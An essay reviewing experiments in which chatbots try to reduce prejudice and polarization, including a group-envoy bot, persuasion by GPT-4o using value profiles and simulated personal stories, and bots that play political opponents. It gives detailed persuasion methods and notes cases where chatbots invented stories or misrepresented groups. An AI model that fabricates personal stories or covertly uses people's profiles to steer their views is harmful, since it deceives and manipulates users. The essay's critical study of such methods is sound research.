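The Afghan discussions worked only because everyone knew English. In *GroupEnvoy*, Hata, Chujo and colleagues (2026) designed a chatbot for groups that don't share a language or are too nervous to meet. The chatbot passes on the views of actual members of the outgroup rather than playing an invented one.

The researchers first asked three Chinese students at Japanese universities to discuss, in Chinese, how to prevent conflicts between Chinese and Japanese students in an imaginary dormitory. The students introduced themselves in writing and agreed on a plan. The researchers then put the introductions, the plan and a transcript of the discussion into the instructions for Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, which answered in Japanese. They also instructed the model not to endorse proposals that contradicted what the Chinese students had said, to point out when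 it was guessing, and to ask at most one question at a time.

Seventeen Japanese students then worked on the same problem by video call, in groups of two or three. Nine spent half an hour discussing their plan with GroupEnvoy, while one member of each group typed. The other eight spent the time reading and discussing a document with the same material in translation. The table shows average scores on seven-point scales before and after.

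| Measure | Chatted: before | Chatted: after | Read: before | Read: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety about contact | 5.30 | 4.13 | 4.40 | 4.06 |
| Understanding of the outgroup's perspective | 2.54 | 4.06 | 3.81 | 4.63 |
| Wish for contact with Chinese students | 4.81 | 5.52 | 4.92 | 5.62 |
| Attitude toward Chinese people in general | 3.92 | 4.53 | 4.50 | 5.03 |

With both formats combined, the students improved significantly on seven of the eight measures. None of the differences between chatting and reading was significant. Hata and colleagues note that the students who chatted improved more on anxiety and perspective-taking, and suggest that the study was too small to confirm the difference.

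That may be right, but the difference in starting scores could also explain the result. The students who chatted began with more anxiety and a poorer sense of the Chinese students' perspective, so they had more room to improve. By the end, the two groups were nearly equal on anxiety, and the readers still scored higher on perspective-taking. The study also had no group that did the task without any Chinese views, so it can't show that either format helped. Demand effects are a risk here too.

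The interviews are more informative about how the formats might differ. Most of the students who chatted said they had become less anxious. One explained that an inappropriate remark couldn't hurt GroupEnvoy, since it has no feelings. But most of those who chatted didn't feel any keener to meet Chinese students, while half of the readers said they did. In the questionnaire, however, the wish for contact rose equally in both formats. Readers also found it easier to imagine the Chinese students as individuals, because GroupEnvoy tended to summarize what "the members" thought.

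Some students also relied on the bot to understand the other group for them. One assumed that GroupEnvoy would take the Chinese students' perspective "for me" and made no active effort to do so. If cognitive empathy depends on that effort, a chatbot that explains the other side too readily may hinder it. Hata and colleagues recommend that the bot ask users what they think the other group's view is before explaining it. The same advice would apply to AI companions, for example when a user has quarreled with her mother.

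### Redrawing the boundary

GroupEnvoy tries to improve how people feel about an outgroup. A chatbot could also try to persuade people to see the outgroup's members as part of their own group. This strategy comes from the common ingroup identity model. People tend to favor members of their own group, so they should also favor outsiders they come to see as members. The shared identity can be a single one ("we are all Americans") or a dual one, in which immigrants are both American and Latin American.

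Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst (2026), in *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?*, tested both versions in a preregistered experiment on attitudes toward immigrants from Latin America. The analysis covered 658 white American adults who were not of Latin American origin. Participants first explained their views on how different groups should live together, then had five rounds of conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model argued for a common identity, a dual identity, or the view that immigrants and white Americans are separate and perhaps incompatible groups, depending on the condition. In the control condition, it changed the subject to technology in everyday life.

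Both inclusive conversations made people less likely to see immigrants as a separate group (d of about 0.3). The dual-identity conversation also made people more likely to see immigrants as both American and members of an immigrant group (d = 0.39). However, no conversation made people significantly more likely to see immigrants simply as Americans, not even the one that argued for that view. Jeboda and colleagues suggest that accepting a dual identity is a smaller step than accepting a single shared one.

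People's willingness to help immigrants changed much less. The researchers asked how likely people were to act on immigrants' behalf, for example by signing petitions. On a seven-point scale, the average was 3.85 after the common-identity conversation and 3.45 in the control group (d = 0.24). That difference was significant, but the overall test across all four conditions was not. Willingness to give money or goods did not change significantly in any condition.

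Participants in the experiment could also leave an e-mail address to hear from up to three organizations that help immigrants. Very few did, and the conversations made no significant difference to sign-ups. With so few sign-ups, the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Belief in the value of diversity was slightly higher after both inclusive conversations, but not significantly so.

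The researchers' exclusions make even the positive results less certain. They had planned to drop anyone who answered incorrectly when asked afterwards what the chatbot had mainly talked about. In the common-identity condition, 65% answered incorrectly, many because they thought the chatbot had argued for a dual identity. Coders who did not know the assignments confirmed that nearly all of these conversations had delivered the intended message, so the researchers relaxed the rule for that condition. They still dropped about 35% of people there and 25% in the dual-identity condition, but only 2% in the control group.

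Random assignment makes groups comparable, but dropping people unevenly afterwards can undo this. Those who could correctly describe the common-identity message may have been more attentive or more sympathetic to it. When the researchers applied the original rule, the effects on how people categorized immigrants were much the same, but seeing immigrants as less separate no longer significantly predicted a greater willingness to act.

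The conversation that stressed differences had no significant effect on any of these measures. This is somewhat reassuring, since a chatbot that can bring groups together might also be able to drive them apart. But a shared American identity came up about as much in those conversations as in the common-identity ones, so the message may not have been very divisive. Jeboda and colleagues warn that longer or more sophisticated attempts could work. Five rounds with an unfamiliar chatbot are also a poor guide to how a companion might affect its user if it agreed every evening that immigrants don't fit in.

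### Who may speak for a group

A chatbot that represents a group may misrepresent it, and the group's members have usually had no say in it. Hata and colleagues tried to make GroupEnvoy accurate by basing it on what real people had said. Two of the three Chinese students agreed to check its 30 replies. One accepted 29 as things the students had said or would agree with, and the other accepted 28. In the rejected replies, the bot had mixed up details of different students' lives or added claims unsupported by their discussion. The researchers recommend keeping each person's material separate and linking personal stories to passages that someone can check.

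This shows that GroupEnvoy mostly represented the views of three people accurately. They were aged 19 to 24 and had chosen to study in Japan. They gave written consent and received a gift card, but they could consent only for themselves. The design makes it easy to forget that GroupEnvoy represents only these three, because the researchers wanted users to see it as typical of Chinese students. Contact changes attitudes toward a whole group only if people see the individual they met as typical of it. But users who see GroupEnvoy that way are more likely to take three people's opinions for those of thousands.

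Hata and colleagues reply that anyone who uses such a system should draw on people who match the group it represents, include different subgroups, and make clear whose views it reflects. These steps would help with accuracy, but they would not settle whether a well-chosen sample can give permission on behalf of the rest of the group.

A bot can also misrepresent a group by being too agreeable. Several of the Japanese students felt that GroupEnvoy was accommodating them, despite its instructions, and one said that ignoring the differences between cultures "defeats the purpose." Users who get used to an envoy that gives way may be disappointed by people who don't. (Bots that play political opponents can have the opposite fault and be more extreme than the people they represent.)

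Counter-stereotypical products raise a different problem because they are deliberately selective. A company would decide which traits count as stereotypes and which version of a group its customers meet. Hermann and colleagues discuss how to avoid accidentally reinforcing prejudice, which is a real risk, but avoiding it would still leave those decisions to the company.

Even a friendly description of a group may not be one its members would choose. Jeboda and colleagues note that minorities tend to prefer a dual identity to a common one, partly because they value what makes them distinct. The majority may also treat its own habits as the standard for being American and look down on people who depart from them. A chatbot that argues that immigrants are simply Americans could therefore increase goodwill toward them while describing them in a way they don't accept.

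Television producers have never asked for a group's permission either, but their programs are public. Although nobody polled gay men before *Will & Grace* aired, gay viewers could watch it, complain about it and write something better. Conversations with a chatbot are usually private and different each time, so the people it describes have no way of knowing what it told someone about them.

They may also miss out on the benefits. Hata and colleagues cite experiments in which members of less powerful groups gained more from having the other side listen to them than from imagining its point of view. The Chinese students in the GroupEnvoy study explained their views, but no Japanese student answered them directly. The study also did not measure whether the Chinese students' feelings about Japanese students changed.

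## A chatbot that argued for transgender rights

A chatbot can also argue for a group without speaking as one of its members. In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that tried to increase Americans' support for transgender people. They modeled it on deep canvassing, in which volunteers go door to door, ask voters about their experiences, listen without judging, and try to change their minds.

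### Ten minutes on the doorstep

In December 2014, Miami-Dade County in Florida passed a law protecting transgender people from discrimination in housing, employment and public accommodations. Two LGBT organizations feared a backlash and sent 56 canvassers to talk to voters. Broockman and Kalla (2016) measured the results.

The canvassers knocked unannounced and told voters that they might have to decide whether to repeal the law. They asked voters what they thought and showed them a video with arguments on both sides. Then they asked voters about a time when other people had judged them negatively for being different, and encouraged them to see a parallel with transgender people's experiences. At the end, they asked voters whether and how the conversation had changed their minds. The visit took about ten minutes.

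Broockman and Kalla designed the experiment to hide its purpose. They first invited registered voters to an online survey on many topics, with no mention of canvassing. They randomly assigned the 1,825 respondents to a visit about transgender people or one about recycling, and 501 of them came to the door. They then sent these people further surveys, with a few questions about transgender people scattered among dozens of others. Voters had little reason to connect the surveys with the visit, so demand effects are much less of a worry than in most of the chatbot experiments.

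Voters who had talked with canvassers about transgender people rated transgender people about 10 points warmer on the feeling thermometer than voters who had talked about recycling. By comparison, Americans' average warmth toward gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points from 1998 to 2012. The first group was still more accepting of transgender people three months later, when the last survey began. Canvassers who were not transgender also made voters more accepting, so meeting a transgender person can't be the whole explanation.

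The effect on support for the law did not appear in the first two surveys. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many voters didn't know the word "transgender," and once they defined it in the question, the canvassed voters were 0.36 points more supportive than the other group on a seven-point scale. They then showed everyone an attack ad from a campaign against a similar law. Support fell in both groups, but the gap remained. By three months, the effect of the ad had worn off and the gap was still 0.30 points.

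These results mattered partly because *Science* had recently retracted a study of one of the same organizations' canvassing on same-sex marriage. But the sample of 501 people was small, and later experiments found smaller effects. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) reports three preregistered trials in which canvassers reached 6,869 voters. Among people who began the conversation, the effect on attitudes toward transgender people was d = 0.10 at the door and 0.08 by phone, compared with 0.22 in the Miami study. The organizations in the new trials had less practice, which may explain some of the difference.

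One of the trials, on attitudes toward unauthorized immigrants, also helps show which part of the conversation works. In some conversations, canvassers told stories about immigrants they knew, or about themselves if they were immigrants, and asked voters to describe a time when someone had shown them compassion. Other conversations left out the stories but kept the arguments and the corrections of common misconceptions. The conversations with stories made attitudes more favorable, an effect that was still present an average of four and a half months later, while those without stories had no detectable effect. The conversations without stories were also shorter (five minutes against eleven), but in a separate trial on attitudes toward transgender people, a shorter version in which canvassers showed a video of a transgender woman's story worked about as well as the full one.

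This is a problem for anyone who wants to automate deep canvassing, because a language model produces arguments more easily than anything else and has no experiences of its own to tell stories about.

### Arguing from the listener's own values

Crabtree and colleagues added a second technique, moral reframing, which means arguing for a position by appealing to values the listener already holds. An advocate might present same-sex marriage to a conservative as a matter of family stability instead of equality.

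The technique usually draws on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into five kinds: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. According to the theory, American progressives give most weight to care and fairness, while conservatives often prioritize the other three. An argument about equal treatment might therefore fail to persuade a listener who cares more about respect for authority.

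Human canvassers have to work out a stranger's values on the doorstep. In *Personalizing Moral Reframing in Interpersonal Conversation*, Kalla, Levine and Broockman tested whether they can. Canvassers for Planned Parenthood listened for the moral values of 1,034 voters and adapted their case for abortion rights to those values. The conversations had large effects on voters' interest in taking action, and there was some evidence that they also changed voters' policy views. A chatbot doesn't need to listen for values if it is first given a person's answers to a questionnaire.

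### How the chatbot worked

Crabtree and colleagues ran their preregistered experiment in November 2024. They recruited American adults through a survey company, with quotas for age, gender, race and region, and randomized 2,877 of them. The chatbot talked with 1,430 of these people, and the other 1,447 had no conversation.

Before this, everyone filled in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. In one part, they rated how relevant considerations are to judging right and wrong, such as whether someone suffered emotionally or whether someone showed a lack of respect for authority. In the other, they rated how much they agreed with statements such as "I am proud of my country's history." They also rated their warmth toward transgender people and answered questions about transgender rights.

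A program then turned the answers into a profile and added it to GPT-4o's instructions. According to Bosley, Crabtree and colleagues' plan for the study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of AI-Powered Personalized Persuasion on Support for Transgender Rights*, the profile was to contain the person's answers to the moral questions, thermometer rating, views on transgender rights and own estimate of how much they knew about the subject.

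The instructions told the model to act as an expert persuader whose goal was to increase support for transgender rights. It was to

1. make contact and ask for the person's opinion,
2. bring out the person's values and affirm them,
3. build understanding through shared values or simulated personal stories,
4. argue for transgender rights in terms of the values in the profile, and
5. reinforce the main points and suggest something the person could do.

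The model was also supposed to be brief and respectful, write at a ninth-grade level, and look for common ground instead of arguing with people who resisted. The conversation lasted about six exchanges. *Can AI Reduce Prejudice at Scale?* (Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reports that the researchers added a short delay before each reply to mimic a person typing.

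In one conversation, a participant began by saying they didn't recognize people who see themselves as transgender but could live with them. The chatbot asked whether they knew anyone transgender. The participant knew a few, and had become more comfortable with them over time. The chatbot then praised compassion for the suffering as "a crucial virtue you hold," although the participant had not mentioned compassion in the chat. This praise comes almost word for word from a statement in the questionnaire. By the end, the participant had agreed that transgender people should be able to use the bathrooms that match their gender identity, and expressed interest in contacting lawmakers or joining an advocacy group.

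Crabtree and colleagues also give examples of how the arguments could vary. The chatbot cited medical associations and military leaders to someone concerned with authority. Another person, who cared most about purity, said they wouldn't hire a transgender worker. The chatbot talked to this person about religious teachings on human dignity, and later about cultures that have honored people outside the two usual gender categories as healers or spiritual guides.

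### Right after the chat and a week later

The researchers measured four things right after the conversation and again a week later. The first was the feeling thermometer. The second, an attitudes index, averaged people's agreement with three statements about equal rights and legal protection. The third, an intentions index, averaged how likely they said they were to sign a petition, share messages on social media, or discuss transgender rights with friends and family. The fourth combined the other three.

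The table gives the estimated effect of the chat, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses.

| Measure | Right after | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling thermometer (0 to 100) | 3.94 (2.41 to 5.53) | 1.71 (−0.74 to 4.70) |
| Attitudes | 0.088 (0.025 to 0.157) | 0.087 (−0.019 to 0.204) |
| Intentions | 0.231 (0.151 to 0.306) | 0.043 (−0.083 to 0.170) |
| Combined index | 0.221 (0.154 to 0.295) | 0.096 (−0.022 to 0.229) |

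These are "doubly robust" estimates, which correct for differences between the groups in two ways. They adjust each person's outcome for their answers before the experiment, and they give extra weight to people who resemble those who dropped out. The estimates are reliable if either correction is right, even if the other is somewhat off.

All four immediate effects are statistically significant but small. Crabtree and colleagues describe the effects on the indices as fractions of a standard deviation, but their standard errors imply that individual scores had standard deviations of about 1.1 points for attitudes and 1.3 for intentions. Dividing by these figures gives a d of roughly 0.08 for attitudes and 0.18 for intentions. The thermometer effect is about 0.13, because people's warmth toward transgender people varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 31 points. The earlier version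 of the study reports similar values, from 0.11 to 0.21. All these effects are far smaller than the effect of the Republican chatbot on Democrats.

A week later, none of these effects was significant. Crabtree and colleagues conclude that the gains diminished over time. That is a fair description of the effect on intentions, which fell by about four-fifths, from 0.231 to 0.043, with confidence intervals that barely overlap.

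It is a poor description of attitudes, where the estimate hardly moved, from 0.088 on the first day to 0.087 a week later. It stopped being significant because the sample had shrunk from about 2,700 people to 1,155, which made the estimate much less precise. The data are compatible with an effect that lasted in full and with one that disappeared. In the simplest comparison, with no corrections, the difference in attitudes was larger after a week (0.186, against 0.127 on the first day) and still significant. The thermometer falls between the other two measures. Its estimate dropped by more than half, but the intervals overlap so much that chance could account for the drop.

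One possible reason intentions faded so much faster is that the chatbot finished by suggesting ways to take action, and the researchers asked participants immediately afterward how likely they were to do so. Someone who had just told a friendly chatbot that they might contact a lawmaker would look inconsistent if they then said they would never sign a petition. That pressure would be gone a week later. If this explanation is right, the largest immediate effect was partly a demand effect, and the smaller effect on attitudes may be the more meaningful result. The researchers didn't measure whether anyone actually signed a petition.

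### The people who left

Of the people assigned to the chatbot, 12.2% dropped out before answering the final questions on the first day, compared with 1.5% of the control group. This isn't surprising, since the chatbot group had to hold a conversation and the control group only had to turn the page. But the people who dislike transgender people most may well be the most likely to abandon a chat that argues for transgender rights. If they leave the chatbot group but stay in the control group, the chatbot group will look more supportive even if the chatbot persuaded nobody.

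The researchers' corrections deal with part of this problem. They knew how warm everyone had felt toward transgender people beforehand, so they could adjust for the loss of people who started out cold, but not for differences they hadn't measured. For example, two people might both rate their warmth toward transgender people at 30, but one might be much more irritated by being lectured.

Crabtree and colleagues therefore also calculated a worst case, using a method called Lee bounds. It assumes that the extra people who left the chat group, about one in nine, would have been the least supportive of all, so it removes the same share of the least supportive people from the control group. The chat group's thermometer rating is then 2.01 points below the control group's instead of 3.94 above it. The effects on attitudes and the combined index also turn slightly negative. Only the effect on intentions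 stays positive, at 0.07.

The true effect is probably nowhere near the worst case, since people also leave online surveys because they are bored or their phone rings. Still, the direction of the worst-case assumption is quite plausible, so the corrected estimates may be somewhat too high.

By the second survey, another 57.9% of the remaining chat group and 56.0% of the control group had dropped out. The similar rates are reassuring, but only 528 of the 1,430 people assigned to the chatbot answered both surveys, and the worst-case estimate for the thermometer after a week is −5.84.

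Other studies of chatbot canvassers have had the same problem. In *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents*, Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler program that recognized topics in people's messages and replied with prewritten information and stories about transgender people. They ran it on Facebook Messenger in 2023 and collected more than 5,000 survey responses, according to the University of Chicago's *Response Adaptive Experiments*. The estimated effects were positive and statistically significant after adjustment, but people dropped out of the groups at different rates, and the bounds that accounted for this included zero.

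### Which part of the chat did the work

In Miami, canvassers also visited the comparison group, but talked to them about recycling. Crabtree and colleagues' control group talked to nobody. The researchers chose this design because an organization deciding whether to use such a chatbot would want to know how it compares with doing nothing. But the effect could then come from the arguments, from spending several minutes thinking about transgender people, or from wanting to be agreeable after a pleasant exchange.

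Another experiment suggests the content of the conversation does matter. In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues randomly assigned 1,108 Americans to talk with an AI about either immigration or smartphones, in similarly structured conversations. The immigration chat reduced prejudice (d = 0.12) and increased support for pro-immigration policies (d = 0.14), and some of the reduction in prejudice was still detectable five weeks later. These effects are about as small as the ones on attitudes toward transgender people, but because both groups talked with an AI, that alone can't explain them.

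Costello and colleagues also found that the best predictor of change was a sequence in which the AI asked about the person's experience with immigration, the person said they had none, and the AI told a concrete story about an immigrant. Exchanges of information didn't predict change. These are only correlations, but they agree with what Kalla and Broockman found by experiment with human canvassers.

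The evidence for moral matching is weaker. Crabtree and colleagues had another AI model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, score the transcripts for the values the chatbot appealed to. In about nine out of ten conversations, it relied most on fairness, whatever the participant's priorities. It adapted a little, for example by appealing somewhat more to loyalty with people who valued it. It drew mainly on both of the participant's top two values in 36% of the conversations, on one of them in 48%, and on neither in 16%.

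When both values matched, participants ended the chat about 4.8 points warmer toward transgender people than when neither matched, after adjusting for their earlier warmth, moral values, ideology and engagement. A week later, matching no longer predicted any difference in warmth.

Nobody randomized the matching, however. A chatbot that nearly always talks about fairness will match people who value fairness, and those people may already be easier to persuade of equal rights. The adjustments should remove much of this bias, but participants also influence the conversation. Someone warming to the chatbot's argument may start talking about fairness too, and then the chatbot will stay on the subject. In that case persuasion would produce the match instead of the other way around. A proper test would give some people arguments matched to their values and others the same chatbot with somebody else's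 profile.

Moral reframing is meant to reach people who are unmoved by the usual progressive arguments, but attitudes improved less among participants who gave more weight to purity, loyalty or authority. This result counts against the tailoring, though the comparisons were exploratory and the differences didn't hold up across all the measures. Either the chatbot didn't reframe its case enough for these people, or reframing didn't help them much.

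Research on other topics is mixed. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that customized AI messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues found a modest benefit from matching climate change messages to each person's top moral value. But in their three experiments, most liberals and most conservatives had the same top value, care and compassion. If this is generally true, a chatbot that always appealed to compassion would match most people without knowing anything about them.

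### A goal, a profile and some stories

Apart from whether the chatbot worked, three features of its design are relevant to whether anyone should use it, and its modest results don't make them less important.

Nothing the participant said could have changed the chatbot's position, and its instructions treated disagreement as something to work around. Yet it opened with what sounded like an invitation to a discussion, saying that it would love to chat about transgender rights and asking where the participant stood. Human canvassers also set out to persuade and don't expect to be persuaded themselves, but those in Miami introduced themselves as volunteers for a named organization and showed voters the arguments on both sides.

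The chatbot also used a profile of each participant's values to choose its arguments. A good canvasser tries to do the same, but using only what the voter chooses to reveal in conversation. The participants had filled in a questionnaire about right and wrong a few minutes earlier, and had no obvious reason to expect that a chatbot would use their answers to persuade them. The argument about medical associations may have been sound, but the chatbot chose it for people who value authority because it matched that value.

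The canvassers talked about their own lives or people they knew, while GPT-4o's instructions allowed it to simulate personal stories. In one example, it told a participant about a mother whose support for her transgender son had brought them closer. GPT-4o could have written this whether or not such a mother existed. It also addressed one participant on behalf of "those of us who believe in compassion and fairness." Offer-Westort and colleagues' program could not invent stories on the spot, because people had written its messages in advance. The risk of invented stories matters even more if stories are what make deep canvassing effective.

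Crabtree and colleagues defend their work by citing scholars who regard persuasion that promotes inclusion and tolerance as legitimate, and even necessary in a democracy. They also argue that somebody will develop persuasive AI anyway, so it is better for researchers to test it openly, under ethical review, than to leave it to companies and political operatives.

The first argument depends on the goal, and the method would work with other goals. The researchers acknowledge that someone could use it to increase prejudice. They also say that current models may be better at promoting some political views than others, and that nobody knows whether the approach would reduce prejudice against conservatives equally well. The second argument is a good reason to run the experiment, but less clearly a reason for the uses they suggest, which include political campaigns sending chatbots to undecided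 voters and schools adding them to diversity training. Each conversation costs about 15 cents, so cost would not be much of an obstacle.

They also expect that models with longer memories could recall personal details from earlier conversations, build more rapport, and perhaps change people's minds for longer. An AI companion with this kind of memory wouldn't need a questionnaire to learn what users care about, because people who talk to it every evening reveal this without being asked. We can't tell how much difference that would make from six exchanges with an unfamiliar chatbot.

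## Chatbots that played political opponents

In synthetic contact, the chatbot speaks as a member of the outgroup, unlike Crabtree and colleagues' chatbot. Lira Luttges and colleagues tested synthetic contact in five preregistered studies with 3,960 American Democrats and Republicans. One was the experiment in which Democrats who talked with a Republican chatbot for ten minutes felt about 12 points warmer toward Republicans afterward than those who chatted about cats and dogs. The others tested whether people are willing to have such a conversation, whether it corrects their beliefs about the other party, whether it changes what they do, and whether the warmth lasts.

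### Three minutes with an opponent

Contact across party lines can't help people who refuse it. To measure this reluctance, Lira Luttges and colleagues had 608 partisans choose repeatedly between a three-minute text conversation about immigration with a political opponent and some number of minutes spent reflecting on their own death. For about half, the opponent would be a live person, and for the rest it would be an AI that represented the other party. After each choice, a program adjusted the minutes of reflection to find how many the participant thought were as bad as the conversation. Participants had to go through with their final choice, so they had a reason to answer honestly.

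On average, people found three minutes with a human opponent as bad as 9.65 minutes of thinking about death, compared with 5.06 minutes for an AI opponent (d = 0.34). But the medians were 3.38 minutes for the human and 3.00 for the AI, so the typical participant was almost as reluctant to talk to the AI as to the person. A minority with a very strong aversion to human opponents produced most of the difference in averages. A chatbot might be most useful for that minority, since they are the least likely to have the conversation with a person.

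Some participants talked to a real opponent, and nobody insulted or swore at their partner. In one exchange, a Democrat and a Republican agreed that immigrants should come legally, and each said they differed from their own party. Most of these people had chosen to talk, so they may have been unusually easygoing. But a separate experiment described in CIVICA's *Bridging the divide* also suggests that people worry too much about these conversations. Participants expected talking across party lines to be uncomfortable, but they enjoyed it as much as talking with their own side.

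### How an inaccurate chatbot can correct beliefs

In the next study, 500 people rated their agreement with six statements about the environment, such as "I would describe myself as environmentally responsible," on a scale from 1 to 5. They also guessed how a typical member of the other party would answer. Then they talked about environmental policy for ten minutes with GPT-4o, which had instructions to answer as a member of that party but no scripted positions. After the conversation, they guessed the typical member's answers again.

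The researchers also put the six statements to the chatbots. The table shows the average answers.

| Party | Members' own answers | The other side's guess | The chatbot's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 3.73 | 2.16 | 3.08 |
| Democrats | 4.15 | 3.96 | 4.58 |

Both chatbots were more extreme than the people they represented. The Republican chatbot sounded less concerned about the environment than real Republicans, and the Democratic one sounded more concerned than real Democrats. Even so, people's guesses became more accurate.

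Democrats' average guess about Republicans was 2.16, the chatbot's position was 3.08, and the correct answer was 3.73. Moving from 2.16 toward the chatbot's position would therefore make the guess more accurate. A Democrat who believed the chatbot completely would be wrong by about 0.64 points, compared with 1.57 for the average guess.

For Republicans, by contrast, the true figure lay between their own guess and the chatbot's position. If a Republican who guessed 3.96 for Democrats moved halfway to the chatbot's 4.58, the new guess would be 4.27, slightly closer to the true 4.15. Moving all the way would leave the guess off by 0.43, more than twice the original error of 0.19.

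Republicans nevertheless improved, because their individual guesses were less accurate than their average guess suggested. Some guessed far too high and others far too low, and these errors largely canceled out in the average. Individual Republicans were wrong by 0.70 points on average, so many of them could still learn from a chatbot that was wrong by 0.43. After the conversation, the average individual error fell from 0.70 to 0.54 among Republicans and from 1.68 to 1.05 among Democrats.

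People who move toward a chatbot's position end up closer to the truth if the chatbot was closer to it than they were. But the same chatbot can mislead people who are already well informed. A Democrat with several Republican relatives might guess 3.6, and moving from there toward 3.08 would make the guess worse. On a subject where most people already have a fairly accurate idea of the other side, a chatbot with a distorted view could make the average user less accurate. Lira Luttges and colleagues checked accuracy only for these six statements, so their results don't show how accurate the chatbots were about immigration, a topic they used in a later experiment.

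The improvement is also somewhat uncertain. The study had no control group, and people might guess better the second time because they have thought about the question for longer. The guesses were checked against people's descriptions of themselves in an online survey, and most people like to think they are environmentally responsible. Democrats may have been thinking of how Republicans vote when they guessed, in which case they were less mistaken than they appear.

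Warmth toward the other party rose by 4.3 points (d = 0.37). About half of the participants became warmer, and most of the others didn't change.

### From a chatbot to a real conversation

The experiment with the cats-and-dogs chatbot had a second control group, who played the video game *Space Invaders*. They rated Republicans about the same as the cats-and-dogs group did, so chatting with an AI did not by itself change people's ratings. However, the researchers had asked the people who talked to the Republican chatbot to play a nonpartisan policy researcher who wanted to learn how Republicans think. Playing this role may have encouraged them to be fair, which could account for part of the effect.

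The next experiment tested whether talking to a chatbot makes people more willing to talk to an actual opponent. In it, 1,069 Democrats and Republicans spent five minutes either discussing immigration with a chatbot playing a member of the other party or debating cats versus dogs. They then chose between a three-minute conversation with a real member of the other party and three minutes of reflecting on their own death. Of those who talked to the political chatbot, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% of the control group (p = 0.025).

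That is about one extra conversation for every 17 people who used the chatbot. The effect is small, but it is more convincing than a change in thermometer ratings because the choice had consequences for participants. It doesn't necessarily mean that they liked their opponents more. People who had just spent five minutes discussing immigration may have been better prepared to talk about it than the control group, which had practiced arguing about pets.

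To see whether warmth lasts, Lira Luttges and colleagues had 1,104 Democrats talk for five minutes with either a Republican chatbot or the cats-and-dogs chatbot, which served as the control. Right afterward, those who had talked to the Republican chatbot were 9.75 points warmer toward Republicans than the control group (d = 0.46). A week later, 84% of the participants answered again, and the estimated difference was 1.03 points (d = 0.05, 95% CI −0.41 to 2.47), which was no longer distinguishable from zero in the researchers' planned analysis.

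Two other analyses were more favorable. Many Democrats had rated Republicans at or near zero, which can distort a comparison of averages. The researchers therefore converted the ratings to percentile ranks, so that each person's score depended on how many others gave lower ratings. By this measure, about 21% of the immediate effect remained, which was statistically significant. They also combined the data with a one-week follow-up of the *Space Invaders* experiment and got a significant d of 0.12. But this figure isn't adjusted for how warm people felt before the chat, because the earlier experiment hadn't measured it. In the newer study, this adjustment cuts the estimate from 0.11 to 0.05, so 0.12 may well be too high.

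All three methods showed that most of the warmth disappeared within a week. The remaining warmth appeared to be concentrated among the strongest partisans, who have the most room to improve, but the planned test of this pattern was not statistically significant.

### An opponent who agrees, and an ally who doesn't

People usually expect political opponents to disagree with them and allies to agree, so it is hard to tell whether they are reacting to a person's party or opinions. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues used a chatbot to separate the two.

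Researchers asked 1,983 Democrats and Republicans to pick a political issue and write a few sentences about their position. Each person then had up to four exchanges with GPT-4.1, which presented itself as speaking from the viewpoint of either the person's own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with the person's position. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of these four combinations (a 2×2 design). They used the chatbot that shared the person's party and agreed with them as the baseline, because most people discuss politics mainly with those who share their views.

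The table shows the differences from that group in thermometer points. Affective polarization is the gap between the two kinds of warmth. Asterisks mark differences that were not statistically significant.

| Chatbot | Own party | Other party | Gap | Gap after a month or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent who agreed | −1.03 | +4.27 | −5.29 | −1.23* |
| Ally who disagreed | −2.28 | +0.86* | −3.12 | −0.63* |
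| Opponent who disagreed | −0.74* | +2.28 | −3.02 | −1.75* |

Before the chat, the gap averaged 47.5 points, so the opponent who agreed reduced it by about a ninth. People's own positions on the issue didn't become significantly more moderate or more extreme. At least a month later, 82% of participants answered a follow-up survey presented as an unrelated study. None of the differences in the gap was still significant.

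The comparison is with an ally who agreed rather than with no conversation, so these figures could partly reflect that ally making people more polarized. The two chatbots that disagreed were also instructed to correct people's overestimates of how far apart the parties are. That may be why even an opponent who disagreed made people somewhat warmer toward the other side.

The chatbot opponent that agreed with participants and the chatbot ally that disagreed with them both reduced polarization. With the opponent, about four-fifths of the reduction came from greater warmth toward the other party. With the ally, nearly three-quarters came from less warmth toward the participant's own party, and the small increase in warmth toward the other party could easily be due to chance.

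If the aim is for people to get along with their political opponents, merely liking their own side less achieves very little. A Democrat who feels a little colder toward fellow Democrats but no warmer toward Republicans has no new reason to treat Republicans better.

However, people who are less attached to their party might be readier to criticize its leaders, and it is useful to know that one's allies don't all think alike. Participants who had talked to the chatbot playing an ally who disagreed with them placed their party's position 5.4 points further from their own on a 100-point scale than the comparison group did. After a month the difference was still 3.9 points, and it was the only effect that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. So participants may have learned something about disagreement within their party from the chatbot. But Kim and colleagues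 found no significant change in support for undemocratic practices and political violence by participants' own party, though support was already so low that it had little room to fall.

The opponent who agreed had the most encouraging effect but could also mislead people. It agreed with a Democrat's position from the viewpoint of "many Republicans," whether or not many Republicans held that position. Participants seem to have noticed, since on average they rated both the opponent who agreed and the ally who disagreed below the midpoint for how accurately they represented their party. The opponent who agreed still made people think the other party's position was 11.3 points closer to their own. Partisans tend to exaggerate their differences, so this may have made some participants' beliefs more accurate, but the researchers didn't compare those beliefs with what party members really thought.

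A chatbot can misrepresent political opponents by being too extreme, as Lira Luttges and colleagues' chatbots were, or too agreeable. An overly agreeable chatbot may make users feel warmer toward opponents in the short run than an extreme one would, but it could also leave them unprepared for real opponents.

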